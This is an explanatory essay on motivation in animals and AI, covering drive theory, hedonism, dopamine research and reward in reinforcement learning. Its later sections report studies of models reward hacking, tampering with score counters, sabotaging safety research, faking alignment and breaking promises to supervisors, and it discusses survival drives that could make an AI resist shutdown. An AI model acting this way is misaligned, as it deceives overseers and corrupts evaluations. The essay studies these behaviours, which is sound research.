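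A limit can also constrain an agent without motivating it. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, distinguishes internal variables that help control what a system does from those it only records. If a coding agent never checks its quota, the quota will eventually stop it but won't affect its plans before then. And motives can exist without such limits, as when someone wants to finish a crossword.

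Zare's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that a chatbot has anything at stake than to doubt that it has motives. A stored number can produce a motive if it reliably leads the program to pursue some outcome, even if the program would keep working when the number reached zero. A binding limit has a practical advantage because the program can't get around it by producing different text.

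Zare proposes an experiment that compares an agent whose budget really runs out with one that is only told its budget is running out. If the real shortage has a regulatory effect of its own, it should change the agent's planning in ways that the description doesn't. Nobody has yet reported the result. One difficulty is that a language model often learns about its real budget through text too, so the two agents might behave identically until a tool call fails.

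### Would vulnerability make a machine care about others?

Some researchers want machines to have binding needs because they think vulnerability could lead to care. Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Damasio, start from an agent that can suffer damage and die. To survive for long in an unpredictable world, it should keep as many options open as it can. Other agents affect which options remain, so it has reason to help them stay well and able to act. As it comes to rely on them, it may also begin to treat them as part of itself. And if it has learned that some damage is permanent, it should be wary of drastic gambles. The researchers' argument is theoretical, and they don't test it with an experiment of their own.

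The argument gives the agent a reason to help others only as long as it depends on them. A farmer without a tractor has a good reason to look after a horse, but that reason disappears when the tractor arrives. An AI that became much more capable than people might not depend on them for long. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that the agent might come to treat others as part of itself, which would give it a more lasting reason to help, but this is the most speculative step in the argument.

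Yoshida and Man's experiments test part of the idea. In the simplest one, an agent with food could either eat it or pass it to a partner that had no other way to get any. An agent that regulated only its own energy rarely shared, and being able to observe the partner's energy made little difference. It learned to share when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own:

drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

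The partner's hunger then lowered the agent's reward much as its own hunger did. In a larger world, the agent had to carry food to the partner and infer the partner's energy from outward signs. The two survived together for about 350 steps when the agent could only infer the partner's need, and for more than 2,600 when that need was also part of the agent's own drive.

In these two worlds, the partner could do nothing in return. In a third, both agents could move and collect food, and either could have an accident that left it helpless until the other fed it. Agents without the shared drive still didn't learn to help. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite these experiments as support, because sharing a drive extends the self to include someone else. But the agents were vulnerable in every version, and they helped only when the designers had added the partner's need to their own drives. These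 agents were simple and learned by trial and error, and a more far-sighted agent might discover the benefits of helping for itself.

If designers can add a partner's need to an agent's drive, they could also leave out the agent's own. A helper that needed no food and had only its partner's hunger to reduce would have no reason to keep the food. Having its own needs might still help an agent understand others. Yoshida and Man's agents learned to interpret a partner's outward signs from how their own signs changed with their energy. In the larger world, agents with the shared drive kept the pair alive for over 2,600 steps with this training, compared with about 1,200 without it. A language model, by contrast, can learn a great deal about hunger from text without ever being hungry.

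Giving an AI a stake in its own survival could also lead it to resist shutdown. If staying switched on is one of its set points, switching it off would prevent it from meeting a need. An AI might resist shutdown anyway to achieve some other goal, but a survival drive would give it a reason to resist even when shutting down would serve all its other goals. Zare thinks a machine needs stakes of this kind for its emotions to be its own, but warns that such stakes don't make its values good and that a self-preserving system can be dangerous.

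Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares people's priorities. There is little evidence for either claim. Shared vulnerability and mortality have often helped people understand one another, but have not prevented wars.

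Designers can get much of what a body contributes to motivation without making survival one of the needs. The clinic program could have set points for free disk space, unanswered messages and patients' waiting times. Each need would grow when neglected, compete with the others and stop prompting action once met. None would directly give the program a reason to object if the clinics replaced it with one that kept patients waiting less.

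## Is all motivation a pursuit of pleasure and avoidance of pain?

One of the oldest theories of motivation holds that all motives, even ones that seem as different as hunger, curiosity and love for one's children, come from pleasure and pain. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1780) that nature has placed people under "two sovereign masters", pain and pleasure. He thought these determine both what people ought to do and what they actually do. Philosophers call the claim about what people actually do psychological hedonism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure*, psychologists, economists and philosophers widely accepted simple versions of it in the nineteenth century and widely rejected them in the twentieth.

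If every motive depends on pleasure or pain, simulated needs can't give a program motives unless it also has feelings.

### Aims, choices and history

Pleasure could govern what people do in several ways. Suppose Maria visits her grandmother every Sunday. A hedonist might explain this with any of three claims:

- The aim claim: the only things people want for their own sake are pleasure and freedom from pain. Maria wants her grandmother to be happy only because of how it makes Maria feel.
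- The choice claim: expected pleasure and pain cause people's choices. On Sunday morning, Maria finds the thought of the visit more pleasant than the thought of staying in bed, so she goes.
- The history claim: past pleasure and pain shaped the motives people now have. Maria and her grandmother used to bake together, and Maria came to care about her because those afternoons were so enjoyable.

Past pleasure can explain a motive without being its goal, just as survival helps explain hunger without being what a hungry person has in mind. Maria's love of those afternoons could have left her with a final goal that is about her grandmother, not pleasure. People can easily mistake the history claim for the aim claim because they tend to give up activities that never satisfy them, which can make satisfaction look like the point of everything they keep doing.

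In *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, Garson (2016) rejects the aim claim but defends a strong version of the history claim. In this version, people can want anything for its own sake, including someone else's welfare, but such a desire lasts only if it brings them pleasure. The pleasure can come from just thinking about the outcome. A monk who never has sex might still want it all his life because he enjoys imagining it.

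We can test the aim claim by imagining a pill that would give Maria all the pleasure of visiting her grandmother, along with a false memory of the visit, while her grandmother sat at home alone. If Maria wanted only pleasure, the pill would be just as good as the visit. Many people would refuse it. Robert Nozick made the same point in 1974 with his "experience machine", which would provide a whole life of pleasant illusions.

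A hedonist can reply that Maria refuses because the thought of abandoning her grandmother is painful. That may be true, but it supports the choice claim, since a painful thought can put someone off an option even if their goal isn't to relieve that pain. If relief were Maria's goal, she should happily take another pill first to remove the guilt.

### Butler's reply and the evolution of parents

In sermons published in 1726, the English clergyman Joseph Butler gave the best-known reply to the claim that all motivation aims at pleasure or the avoidance of pain. He argued that pleasure usually comes from getting something one wanted, so the desire must exist before the pleasure does. A football fan is delighted when her team wins because she wanted it to win, while someone who doesn't care about football gets no pleasure from the same result. Some pleasures don't require a prior desire, since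 the smell of fresh bread can please a person who didn't want any.

The philosopher Elliott Sober, who named this argument "Butler's stone", objected that it doesn't explain why the fan wanted her team to win. She might have taken up football because she expected supporting a team to be fun, in which case pleasure would still be her final goal. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, rejects two possible answers to Sober but maintains that the argument still has value because it blocks an inference. Given Butler's argument, a hedonist can't conclude that people want only enjoyment just because they enjoy getting what they want.

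Sober thought an argument from evolution was better, and he and the biologist David Sloan Wilson set it out in 1998. They compared two ways natural selection could lead parents to look after their children. It could give parents a final desire for their children's welfare, or it could give them a desire only for their own pleasure and make childcare pleasant.

As Garson explains, Sober and Wilson compared these designs on three points. They thought both were equally available to evolution, because both use ordinary beliefs and desires. Both should also use about the same energy, since wanting a child to eat takes no more effort than wanting to eat. But the pleasure-seeking design is less reliable. Parents who want only pleasure will look after a child only while they believe that doing so brings pleasure, and a few weeks of broken sleep could weaken that belief.

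Stephen Stich replied that the belief might be so deeply rooted that no evidence could change it, which would make the pleasure-seeking parent just as dependable. Garson answers that this design still has more parts that can fail: a desire for pleasure, a belief about what brings it and a resulting desire to help the child. If, hypothetically, each part develops properly 99% of the time, all three do so only about 97% of the time. Even a small difference can matter over many generations.

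Stich also points out that evolution doesn't always find the best design, and the assumption that both designs were equally available is questionable. If Steven Byrnes is right that innate circuits have no access to abstract ideas, such as a child's welfare, evolution might have had to rely on pleasant reactions to things like a baby's smile, and on learning for the rest. But learning could still produce a parent who wants the child to do well for the child's own sake. This would support the history claim but not the aim claim.

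Sober and Wilson's argument doesn't easily extend to the history claim, because the parents they compare differ only in what they want. A brain that maintained its desires without using pleasure would need different mechanisms, and nobody knows whether those would use fewer resources or be more reliable.

### Modern defences of pleasure

Some philosophers still think that pleasure is essential to desire. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, argues that wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when imagining it, or displeasure when imagining not getting it. Galen Strawson's version depends instead on how people feel when they believe they have what they want. Smithies's counterexample to Strawson is Charlotte, who wants to watch an obscure sport again, but only while she is unsure whether she will get the chance. Once she believes she will, she loses interest, so she would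 feel no pleasure. But she wants to watch it now, and she enjoys imagining it.

One argument for the theory is that people can usually tell what they want without studying their own behaviour. Someone can tell whether they want another glass of wine by noticing how the thought of it feels. Smithies also adapts David Lewis's example of a madman who feels pain as other people do, but whose pain drives him to keep his hand over the flame when he burns it. It seems natural to say that he wants the pain to stop, even though he acts to prolong it.

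The theory has trouble with people who do things they don't enjoy. Fred Feldman's example is Bob, who has to walk a long way in the hot sun to buy beer. Smithies replies that Bob may take some pleasure in the walk as a way of getting beer. If he takes none, he doesn't want to walk, and only his desire for beer and his belief that he has to walk to get it motivate him. Similarly, someone might do their duty without wanting to, only because they believe it is right.

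Smithies preserves the link between pleasure and desire by accepting that people can act without desire. The belief that something is one's duty could still be a motive in the broad sense, even if it involves no pleasure. Smithies also points out that the theory doesn't imply that people aim at pleasure, because a parent can enjoy caring for a child without doing it for the enjoyment.

In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers defends a view closer to the choice claim. On this view, when someone deciding whether to phone a friend imagines the call, systems in the brain that evaluate outcomes respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure. That response becomes part of how the person represents the call, and the brain uses it to work out which option has the highest expected value. The person is still choosing the call itself, and pleasure is how their brain rates it.

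Carruthers also thinks that pleasure can be unconscious, as when the gut sends the brain signals about sugar and fat. This makes the claim about choice harder to test. If any favourable rating in the brain counts as pleasure, the claim means little more than that people choose the option their brain rates highest, and a chess program does something similar when it picks a move.

### How pleasure could train a motive

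The history claim has a mathematical version, which comes from reinforcement learning. It works like the rule for updating Q(s, a), except that the animal learns the value of a situation instead of an action. The amount by which its prediction is wrong is the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here *s* is the current situation and *s′* is the next one. V(s) is the value the animal has learned to give the current situation, meaning its prediction of the pleasure to come, and V(s′) is the value of the next. The reward *r* is the pleasure it gets in the current situation, with pain counting as a negative number. As before, γ discounts later rewards, and δ is the error. The animal then updates its prediction:

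new V(s) = old V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each error changes the prediction.

Suppose a lever slides into a rat's cage, and then sugar solution is squirted into the rat's mouth. The lever brings no pleasure, the sugar brings a reward of 1, and then the trial ends. The values of the lever and the sugar both start at 0, α is 0.5, and γ is 0.9.

| Trial | Error at the lever | New value of the lever | Error at the sugar | New value of the sugar |
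| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 | 0.225 | 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.225 = 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 + 0 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first trial, the rat learns only about the sugar. On the second, the lever gains value because it leads to something the rat now expects to enjoy. After many trials, the sugar's value settles at 1 and the lever's at 0.9, and the prediction errors disappear.

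In this example, the rat learns entirely from pleasure, but the values it learns are those of the lever and the sugar. The rat doesn't need to represent pleasure as a goal, or even have any idea of it. The formula doesn't require feeling either, since *r* can be any number, as it is when developers train AI systems.

Animals seem to adjust some of their goals in response to how things feel. Garson describes an experiment in which Anthony Dickinson let a rat drink sugar water and made it sick a few hours later. The next time it had the chance, the rat still went after the sugar water. It lost interest only after it tasted the sugar water again and immediately felt ill. Dickinson thinks the biological function of pleasure and pain is to keep an animal's goals in line with its body's needs. Garson accepts that someone who believes all motivation aims at pleasure or the avoidance of pain could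 also explain the rat's behavior.

### Wanting without liking

If pleasure drives motivation, an animal that stops seeking food should also have stopped enjoying it. For years, many neuroscientists thought this happened when an animal lost dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. Roy Wise proposed that dopamine produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. The philosopher Carolyn Morillo went further in 1990. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she identified pleasure with the release of dopamine and desire with episodes of pleasure. Wise later withdrew his proposal.

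Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, tested the idea by destroying up to 99% of the dopamine in two parts of rats' brains. Rats with this much damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they ignore food right in front of them and starve unless someone feeds them. To find out whether the rats still enjoyed food, the researchers put liquids into the rats' mouths and watched their reactions. Rats normally gape at bitter quinine and respond to sugar with movements such as sticking out their tongues.

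The rats without dopamine reacted normally to both. They also learned to dislike a new taste, and a drug that makes food more pleasant to ordinary rats had its usual effect on them. Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine is necessary for "wanting" rewards but not for "liking" them or for learning new likes and dislikes. The quotation marks indicate brain processes that need not be conscious. A tongue movement can't prove that a rat feels pleasure, but it is better evidence than how hard the rat works for food, because the dispute is about whether pleasure motivates that work.

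Raising dopamine increases wanting. According to the review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, rats with raised dopamine run more eagerly towards sweet food and work harder for it, but changing dopamine levels doesn't reliably change liking in animals or people. Smithies replies that rats with extra dopamine may not really desire the food, since they may take no pleasure in the prospect of eating it. But if so, the rats are motivated without expecting pleasure, which is a problem for the choice claim.

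The evidence in people is weaker. Some patients with Parkinson's disease compulsively take more of the drug L-DOPA, which raises dopamine, even though they don't enjoy it much. But as of 2016, Garson knew of no well-documented case of a person who strongly wanted something while expecting no pleasure from it at all.

### The salt experiment

The dopamine experiments show that wanting and liking can occur separately, but they don't show whether a rat's wants come from past pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, created a want that couldn't have come from past pleasure.

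Researchers trained 12 rats with three levers. When the first lever appeared, a tube squirted salt solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The second lever was followed by sugar solution, and the third by nothing. The rats didn't have to press anything. They soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

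After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that make the brain respond as if the body were short of sodium, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the levers appeared again, but at first no liquid followed, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good.

The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. The sugar lever did not become more attractive, and the rats still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or keener on levers in general. When the rats later received the salt solution, they reacted to it with pleasure about 40 times as much as on any previous day. After the rats had recovered for several days, the salt lever attracted them much less, even though they had not tasted such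 strong salt again in the meantime.

The prediction-error formula gets this wrong. Suppose strong salt brings a reward of −1 and the other numbers are the same as in the sugar example. After long training, the salt lever has a value of −0.9, so a rat should still avoid the lever when it appears on the test day. If no salt follows, the error is 0 − (−0.9) = 0.9, and the value rises to −0.45. Further trials without salt would bring the value closer to 0 but never above 0, so the rat could become indifferent to the lever but not attracted to it. Even if salt followed every time and now brought a reward of +1, the lever's value would not rise above 0 until the fourth trial.

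Robinson and Berridge therefore add the state of the body to the calculation. In their model, which comes from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, the attraction of a cue is

(r + log κ) + γV(s′)

Here *r* is the value the animal has already learned, and κ depends on the current state of the body and brain. When nothing has changed since training, κ is 1, and the learned value stays the same because the logarithm of 1 is 0. With a learned value of −0.9 and no further value to come, raising κ to 5 changes the attraction to about +0.7, using natural logarithms. The formula describes how a cue can change from repulsive to attractive without new learning, but it doesn't explain how the brain raises κ for salt and not for sugar.

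The rats had to learn that this lever meant salt, but they had never learned that such strong salt could be pleasant, so a stored record of past pleasure can't explain their behavior. A system that remembered the taste and worked out its value from the body's current shortage would get the right answer, and Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic version of Hull's drive theory could work this way.

A defender of the choice claim can point out that over 80% of the rats made the facial movements of "liking" in response to the lever. The rats may have been enjoying the prospect of salt, so the experiment doesn't show that they wanted salt without expecting pleasure. It is also unclear how far their behaviour was directed at a goal, since nibbling metal, a bit like the Brelands' raccoons washing coins, doesn't produce the reward.

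Other experiments have had mixed results. In some, rats short of sodium had to taste salt in that state before they would repeat actions that had earlier produced it, much as Dickinson's rat had to taste the sugar water again. In others, they pressed more on a lever they associated with salt, or sought out a sour or bitter drink they had previously tasted mixed with salt. A rat's body can therefore change some of its motives immediately, while others change only after a new experience.

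### Pain that doesn't matter

Even pain, which seems to be the clearest case of a feeling that motivates, does not always do so. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia recognise pain but are not moved by it. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described the first case in 1928. Their patient could tell sharp objects from blunt ones, but when they pricked, pinched or struck her, she hardly reacted and never tried to get away. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of cases since then at about 30.

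In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six more patients, who had all had strokes. They could identify a stimulus as painful, but they didn't pull away or show a normal emotional reaction. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* reports that they seemed unconcerned about this and unable to learn to protect themselves.

These cases suggest that recognising pain is not enough to motivate someone. A hedonist can accept this and say that people are motivated by pain's unpleasantness, which these patients no longer feel. But the patients also failed to react to threatening gestures, and five of the six ignored verbal threats. They may have lost a more general concern for their own safety. If so, their pain might still have been unpleasant in some way without mattering to them, which would mean that unpleasantness is not enough to motivate action either.

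The cases are too few and too varied to settle this. Researchers first blamed damage to the insula, a region deep in the folds of the brain, but the six patients' injuries often extended beyond it. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that nobody has replicated the finding in other patients with insula damage. It describes a man whose insula was severely damaged on both sides and who still responded emotionally to pain.

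### Which claims survive

There is little reason to believe that people ultimately aim only at pleasure and the avoidance of pain. They usually enjoy getting what they want, and past enjoyment probably shaped many of their wants, but neither fact implies that enjoyment is all they want. Still, nobody has strictly disproved the claim, because a defender can always suggest a hidden desire for pleasure behind a kind act.

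Whether pleasure alone determines what humans choose is still an open question. Pleasure at the thought of an outcome probably influences most of their decisions. But in rats, dopamine can change how strongly an outcome attracts them without changing how much they like it, so expected pleasure is probably not the only thing that drives an animal's choices.

The history claim is the most defensible if it says only that past pleasure and pain shaped many motives. This weaker claim doesn't imply that motivation requires feeling. Sloman's robot can acquire a goal without any reward, and Robinson and Berridge's rats were drawn to a lever that had never brought them anything they enjoyed.

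## What happens when an AI is built around reward and punishment?

Past pleasure and pain probably shaped many of the things people now want, and rewards in reinforcement learning shape AI systems in a similar way. A child who enjoys a biscuit from the top shelf will climb up there again, and a program that gets a high score for a piece of code will write similar code more often. This similarity can make a reward seem like artificial pleasure.

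But the child tastes the biscuit, while a language model in training normally has no contact with its reward. The model writes an answer, separate software scores it, and the training procedure then adjusts the network. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, the adjustment is

change in connections = α × R × ∇ log π(answer | question)

Here π(answer | question) is the probability that the network gave to the answer it wrote, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to adjust the connections to make that answer more likely. R is the reward, and α scales the step. A reward of 2 moves the network twice as far as a reward of 1, and a negative reward moves it the other way. The network doesn't receive R as an input, and it has already finished its answer when the reward arrives. Similarly, if a surgeon adjusted an office worker's brain every night according to how well the day went, the worker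 would get better at the job without ever enjoying a bonus.

Some training methods add a second network that learns to predict the reward, much as a rat learns the value of a lever that comes before sugar. Developers usually discard this network and stop computing the reward when training ends. When someone asks a finished chatbot for a recipe, the chatbot gets no reward for a good answer. The user might click a button to approve the answer, and the company might use that click to train a later model, but the click doesn't affect the conversation. Reward therefore has some of the same effects on learning as pleasure, but it usually leaves the finished system with nothing to enjoy, and the system can look forward to a high score only if it has learned to think about scores.

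### Taking pain apart

A negative reward resembles only one part of pain. Yudkowsky asks whether an AI would feel pain if someone punched it in the nose, then separates the functions of pain in people. Pain makes them less likely to repeat whatever led to it, signals that the body is damaged, and takes over their attention so that they think about how to make it stop.

Yudkowsky thinks evolution put all of pain's functions on one channel because it tends to add new functions to whatever already exists. As a result, the functions come on together even when only one of them is useful. Someone with a broken leg may still lie awake all night after learning from the injury and seeing a doctor. Long pain with no escape can even drive people insane.

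He argues that an AI able to reason about its own workings could do these jobs separately. In his example, an AI is crossing a room when something distracts it and it trips over a banana peel:

1. It works out what happened. The distraction made it step on the peel, the fall delayed it, and the same thing could happen again.
2. It finds the processes in its own program that had suggested looking at the floor, which it had ignored, and gives them a higher priority.
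3. It lowers the priority of the processes that drew its attention elsewhere.
4. If it has broken a toe, it reasons that putting weight on the toe would make the fracture worse and make it harder to cross other rooms. It walks carefully and gets the toe repaired.

Changing the AI's priorities replaces negative feedback, and reasoning about the broken toe replaces a damage signal. Yudkowsky says less about attention. Something has to make the AI notice a broken toe while it is busy, but an ordinary alert could do that. Unlike a toothache, which continues after the patient books a dentist, the alert could switch off as soon as the AI had a plan.

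Deliberate feedback could also be more precise than pleasure and pain. After solving a problem, the AI could improve both the method that worked and those that nearly did. Yudkowsky thinks evolution kept automatic feedback, like automatic retaliation, because it came first.

People with pain asymbolia recognise pain but don't protect themselves. They may have lost a more general concern for their own safety, whereas Yudkowsky's AI has a goal that makes a broken toe matter, so their condition doesn't necessarily show that reasoning can't replace the feeling of pain. A bigger problem is that the AI has to identify the cause correctly. If it blames the lighting instead of the distraction, it will adjust the wrong thing. Automatic reward doesn't require this understanding, because over many attempts it weakens whatever tends to come before a fall. Current language models also can't ordinarily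 carry out the second and third steps, because their networks don't change during use.

### An agent that can change its own score

Some people think any signal of success will become an AI's real goal. In what researchers call wireheading, a system obtains its reward signal directly instead of achieving what the signal was meant to measure. The name recalls experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through implanted wires.

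Suppose the clinic program has ten steps left. At each step, it can either book a patient, which adds 1 point to a counter, or change the counter directly to add 100 points.

| Plan | Points on the counter | Patients booked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Book a patient at every step | 10 | 10 |
| Alter the counter once, then book patients | 109 | 9 |
| Alter the counter at every step | 1,000 | 0 |

An agent that ranks futures by whether the task gets done will do the task, even if it predicts that altering the counter would bring 1,000 points. It would alter the counter if it ranked futures by the signal it will receive. Yudkowsky's main reply to the fear of wireheading relies on this difference. He argues that an AI that imagines a future in which it has a huge score but has done no work will judge that future by its current goals, and so will see it as a malfunction to avoid.

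Making the first kind of agent more intelligent only makes it better at reaching the counter. Supervision helps only if it is very reliable. If the operators have a probability *p* of catching the program and wiping out its points, altering the counter at every step earns an average of 1,000 × (1 − *p*) points. This is more than the 10 points from booking a patient when *p* is below 99%. Above 99%, the program books a patient at every step, and nobody watching the appointments could tell that its only goal is to raise the counter.

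Yudkowsky also argues that if an indicator of success, such as a counter, always replaced success as the AI's goal, then the AI's belief about the counter should replace the counter, and so on without end. The replacement therefore isn't inevitable, but it could still happen, since a badly designed system could stop at the counter.

An early case of a program exploiting its own scoring system came from Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko invented rules of thumb and scored them by usefulness, up to 999. One rule nearly reached the top score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program came up with a valuable idea. Lenat had to put some of the code where the rules could not change it. The rule involved no planning and no concept of a score, so a system can end up exploiting its score simply because it keeps whatever scores well. Yudkowsky thought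 that preventing a simple program from changing its goals would work, but that a more capable one would need to understand why exploiting them is a mistake.

### Does training turn reward into a goal?

Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a system trained by reward will not necessarily come to want reward, because reward can strengthen a behaviour without being its goal.

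One of his examples is an AI whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. Before each reward, the AI was recognising rubbish and picking it up, so training strengthens those processes. Later it learns what the button does and could press it itself. But pressing it would train the AI to press the button more, which gets no rubbish into the bin. An AI that cares about binning rubbish therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as someone who loves their family has a reason to avoid a drug that would make them stop caring.

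The usual counterargument is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce systems that aim at reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward, such as clearing up rubbish. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet few people have that as their goal. Certain learning methods have been proven to find the behaviour with the most reward, but the proofs assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive. An agent that explores less may never learn to seek some large rewards, just as someone who never tries cocaine doesn't learn to seek it.

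The protection this gives depends on how easily the system finds the shortcut. If the clinic program has a one-in-a-million chance of altering the counter on each attempt, the chance that it does so at least once in 10,000 attempts is about 1%. If the chance per attempt is one in a thousand, it will almost certainly alter the counter, and the 100 points it gets will strengthen that behaviour much more than 1 point strengthens booking a patient. Turner acknowledges the danger and suggests keeping the button away from the AI until it can understand what pressing would do to it.

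Turner didn't analyse what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already processed a lot of text about rewards, tests and graders. It may therefore consider from the beginning what a grader wants, and training can strengthen this way of thinking whenever it leads to a high score.

Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) explains why training might produce a model that aims for reward. It treats training as a process in which patterns of thought gain influence when the behaviour they cause earns reward. Suppose that 5 out of 100 coding tasks have faulty tests that reject correct code. A model that aims to write correct code passes 95, while one that aims to pass the tests can pass all 100. A collection of habits, one for each kind of fault, could also pass all 100. But the habits don't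 help with a new kind of fault, while the model that aims to pass the tests can work out what to do. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal, and that a model pursuing it doesn't need to reason about how reward serves some other goal.

Mallen and Shlegeris don't conclude that every model will seek reward. Training often ends before a model has found all the ways to exploit its tests, and much of what current models do still comes from pretraining. If developers use only a few kinds of test, a few habits may also be enough to do well on them. Reinforcement learning can make reward a model's goal, especially when the scoring is flawed, but it doesn't guarantee this.

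### Models that learn to satisfy the grader

Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend, had become common by 2025. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports that models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting faults in the tests. When asked, the models disavowed cheating and showed that they knew users would object, so they hadn't misunderstood what users wanted.

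The problem continued in newer models. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software, which made the model's abilities hard to measure. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that if cheating counted as failure, the model had an estimated 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person 11.3 hours. If cheating counted as success, the task length rose to over 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR trusts its test.

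*BAITBENCH* (2026) gave AI agents machine-learning tasks that contained an optional shortcut. Overall, 57.1% of judgements classified the submitted solution as reward hacking. The rate was highest, at 82.5%, on one kind of task, and was 16.3% on another where the data contained nothing useful to learn. A change to the prompt lowered the overall rate by only about 6 percentage points. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, the institute that published Yudkowsky's book, reports a rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The increase may be due to chance, but the request clearly didn't prevent reward hacking.

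None of this shows that the models want high scores, because a habit could produce the same behaviour. Gui (2026) favours that explanation in *Coding or Cheating?*. Gui gave models programming problems in a setting where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for an existing answer, mostly on the hardest problems, and some tried increasingly specialised ways to find one. Gui calls this a shortcut learned in training environments where answers did leak. Searching where there is nothing to find resembles a habit, but a model that tries one method after another, mainly when it can't solve the problem honestly, is also pursuing an outcome flexibly, unlike the goose pulling at an absent egg.

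*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a better way to separate the two. The experiment is like the devaluation test, except that it changes what the model believes about its grader. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The second set reversed these preferences. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should write in different styles. The researchers used documents because a model might not believe a strange preference stated in a prompt, or might recognise it as a test.

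They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in its reinforcement learning and without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly. When the documents instead described conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, the results changed much less during training. The later versions had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just to any authority in the documents.

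The team also tested honesty. An agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that would let it finish its task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
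| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it saw any documents, so the documents hadn't made it less honest. The 9% is remarkable because the model mostly kept its promises once it believed the grader wanted them kept, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. After another team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to exploit tests, its average shift towards the grader's preferred style on short programming tasks rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the exploits, so at least gpt-oss-120b had learned something broader than how to exploit tests.

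This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a motive to satisfy a grader. But the o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The method also can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The experiment didn't offer Turner's choice between reward with no task done and a finished task with no reward, so a model that breaks a promise to finish its work might still choose the finished task.

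Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has an internal representation of graders. When researchers pushed the network's activity away from this representation, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so the representation was helping to guide what the model did.

### The same reward with a different meaning

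In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the team used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and included hints about the weaknesses in the prompt. The training rewarded the models only for passing the tests, but after learning to exploit them, the models also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims.

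The team then told the models in the training prompt that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The models still learned to exploit them, but the wider misbehaviour didn't follow. A likely explanation is that pretraining links cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour, so strengthening one strengthens the rest unless the prompt breaks the link. Similarly, people who learn to bluff at poker don't usually start lying to their friends, because bluffing is part of the game.

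Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model, and 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. They ran each version five times. They measured misbehaviour by averaging ten scores for behaviour such as using blackmail to stop a new monitoring system or falsely accusing a colleague of breaking the law. Models that learned to cheat without the reassuring statement scored between 0.25 and 0.36, where higher is worse. Those trained with it scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

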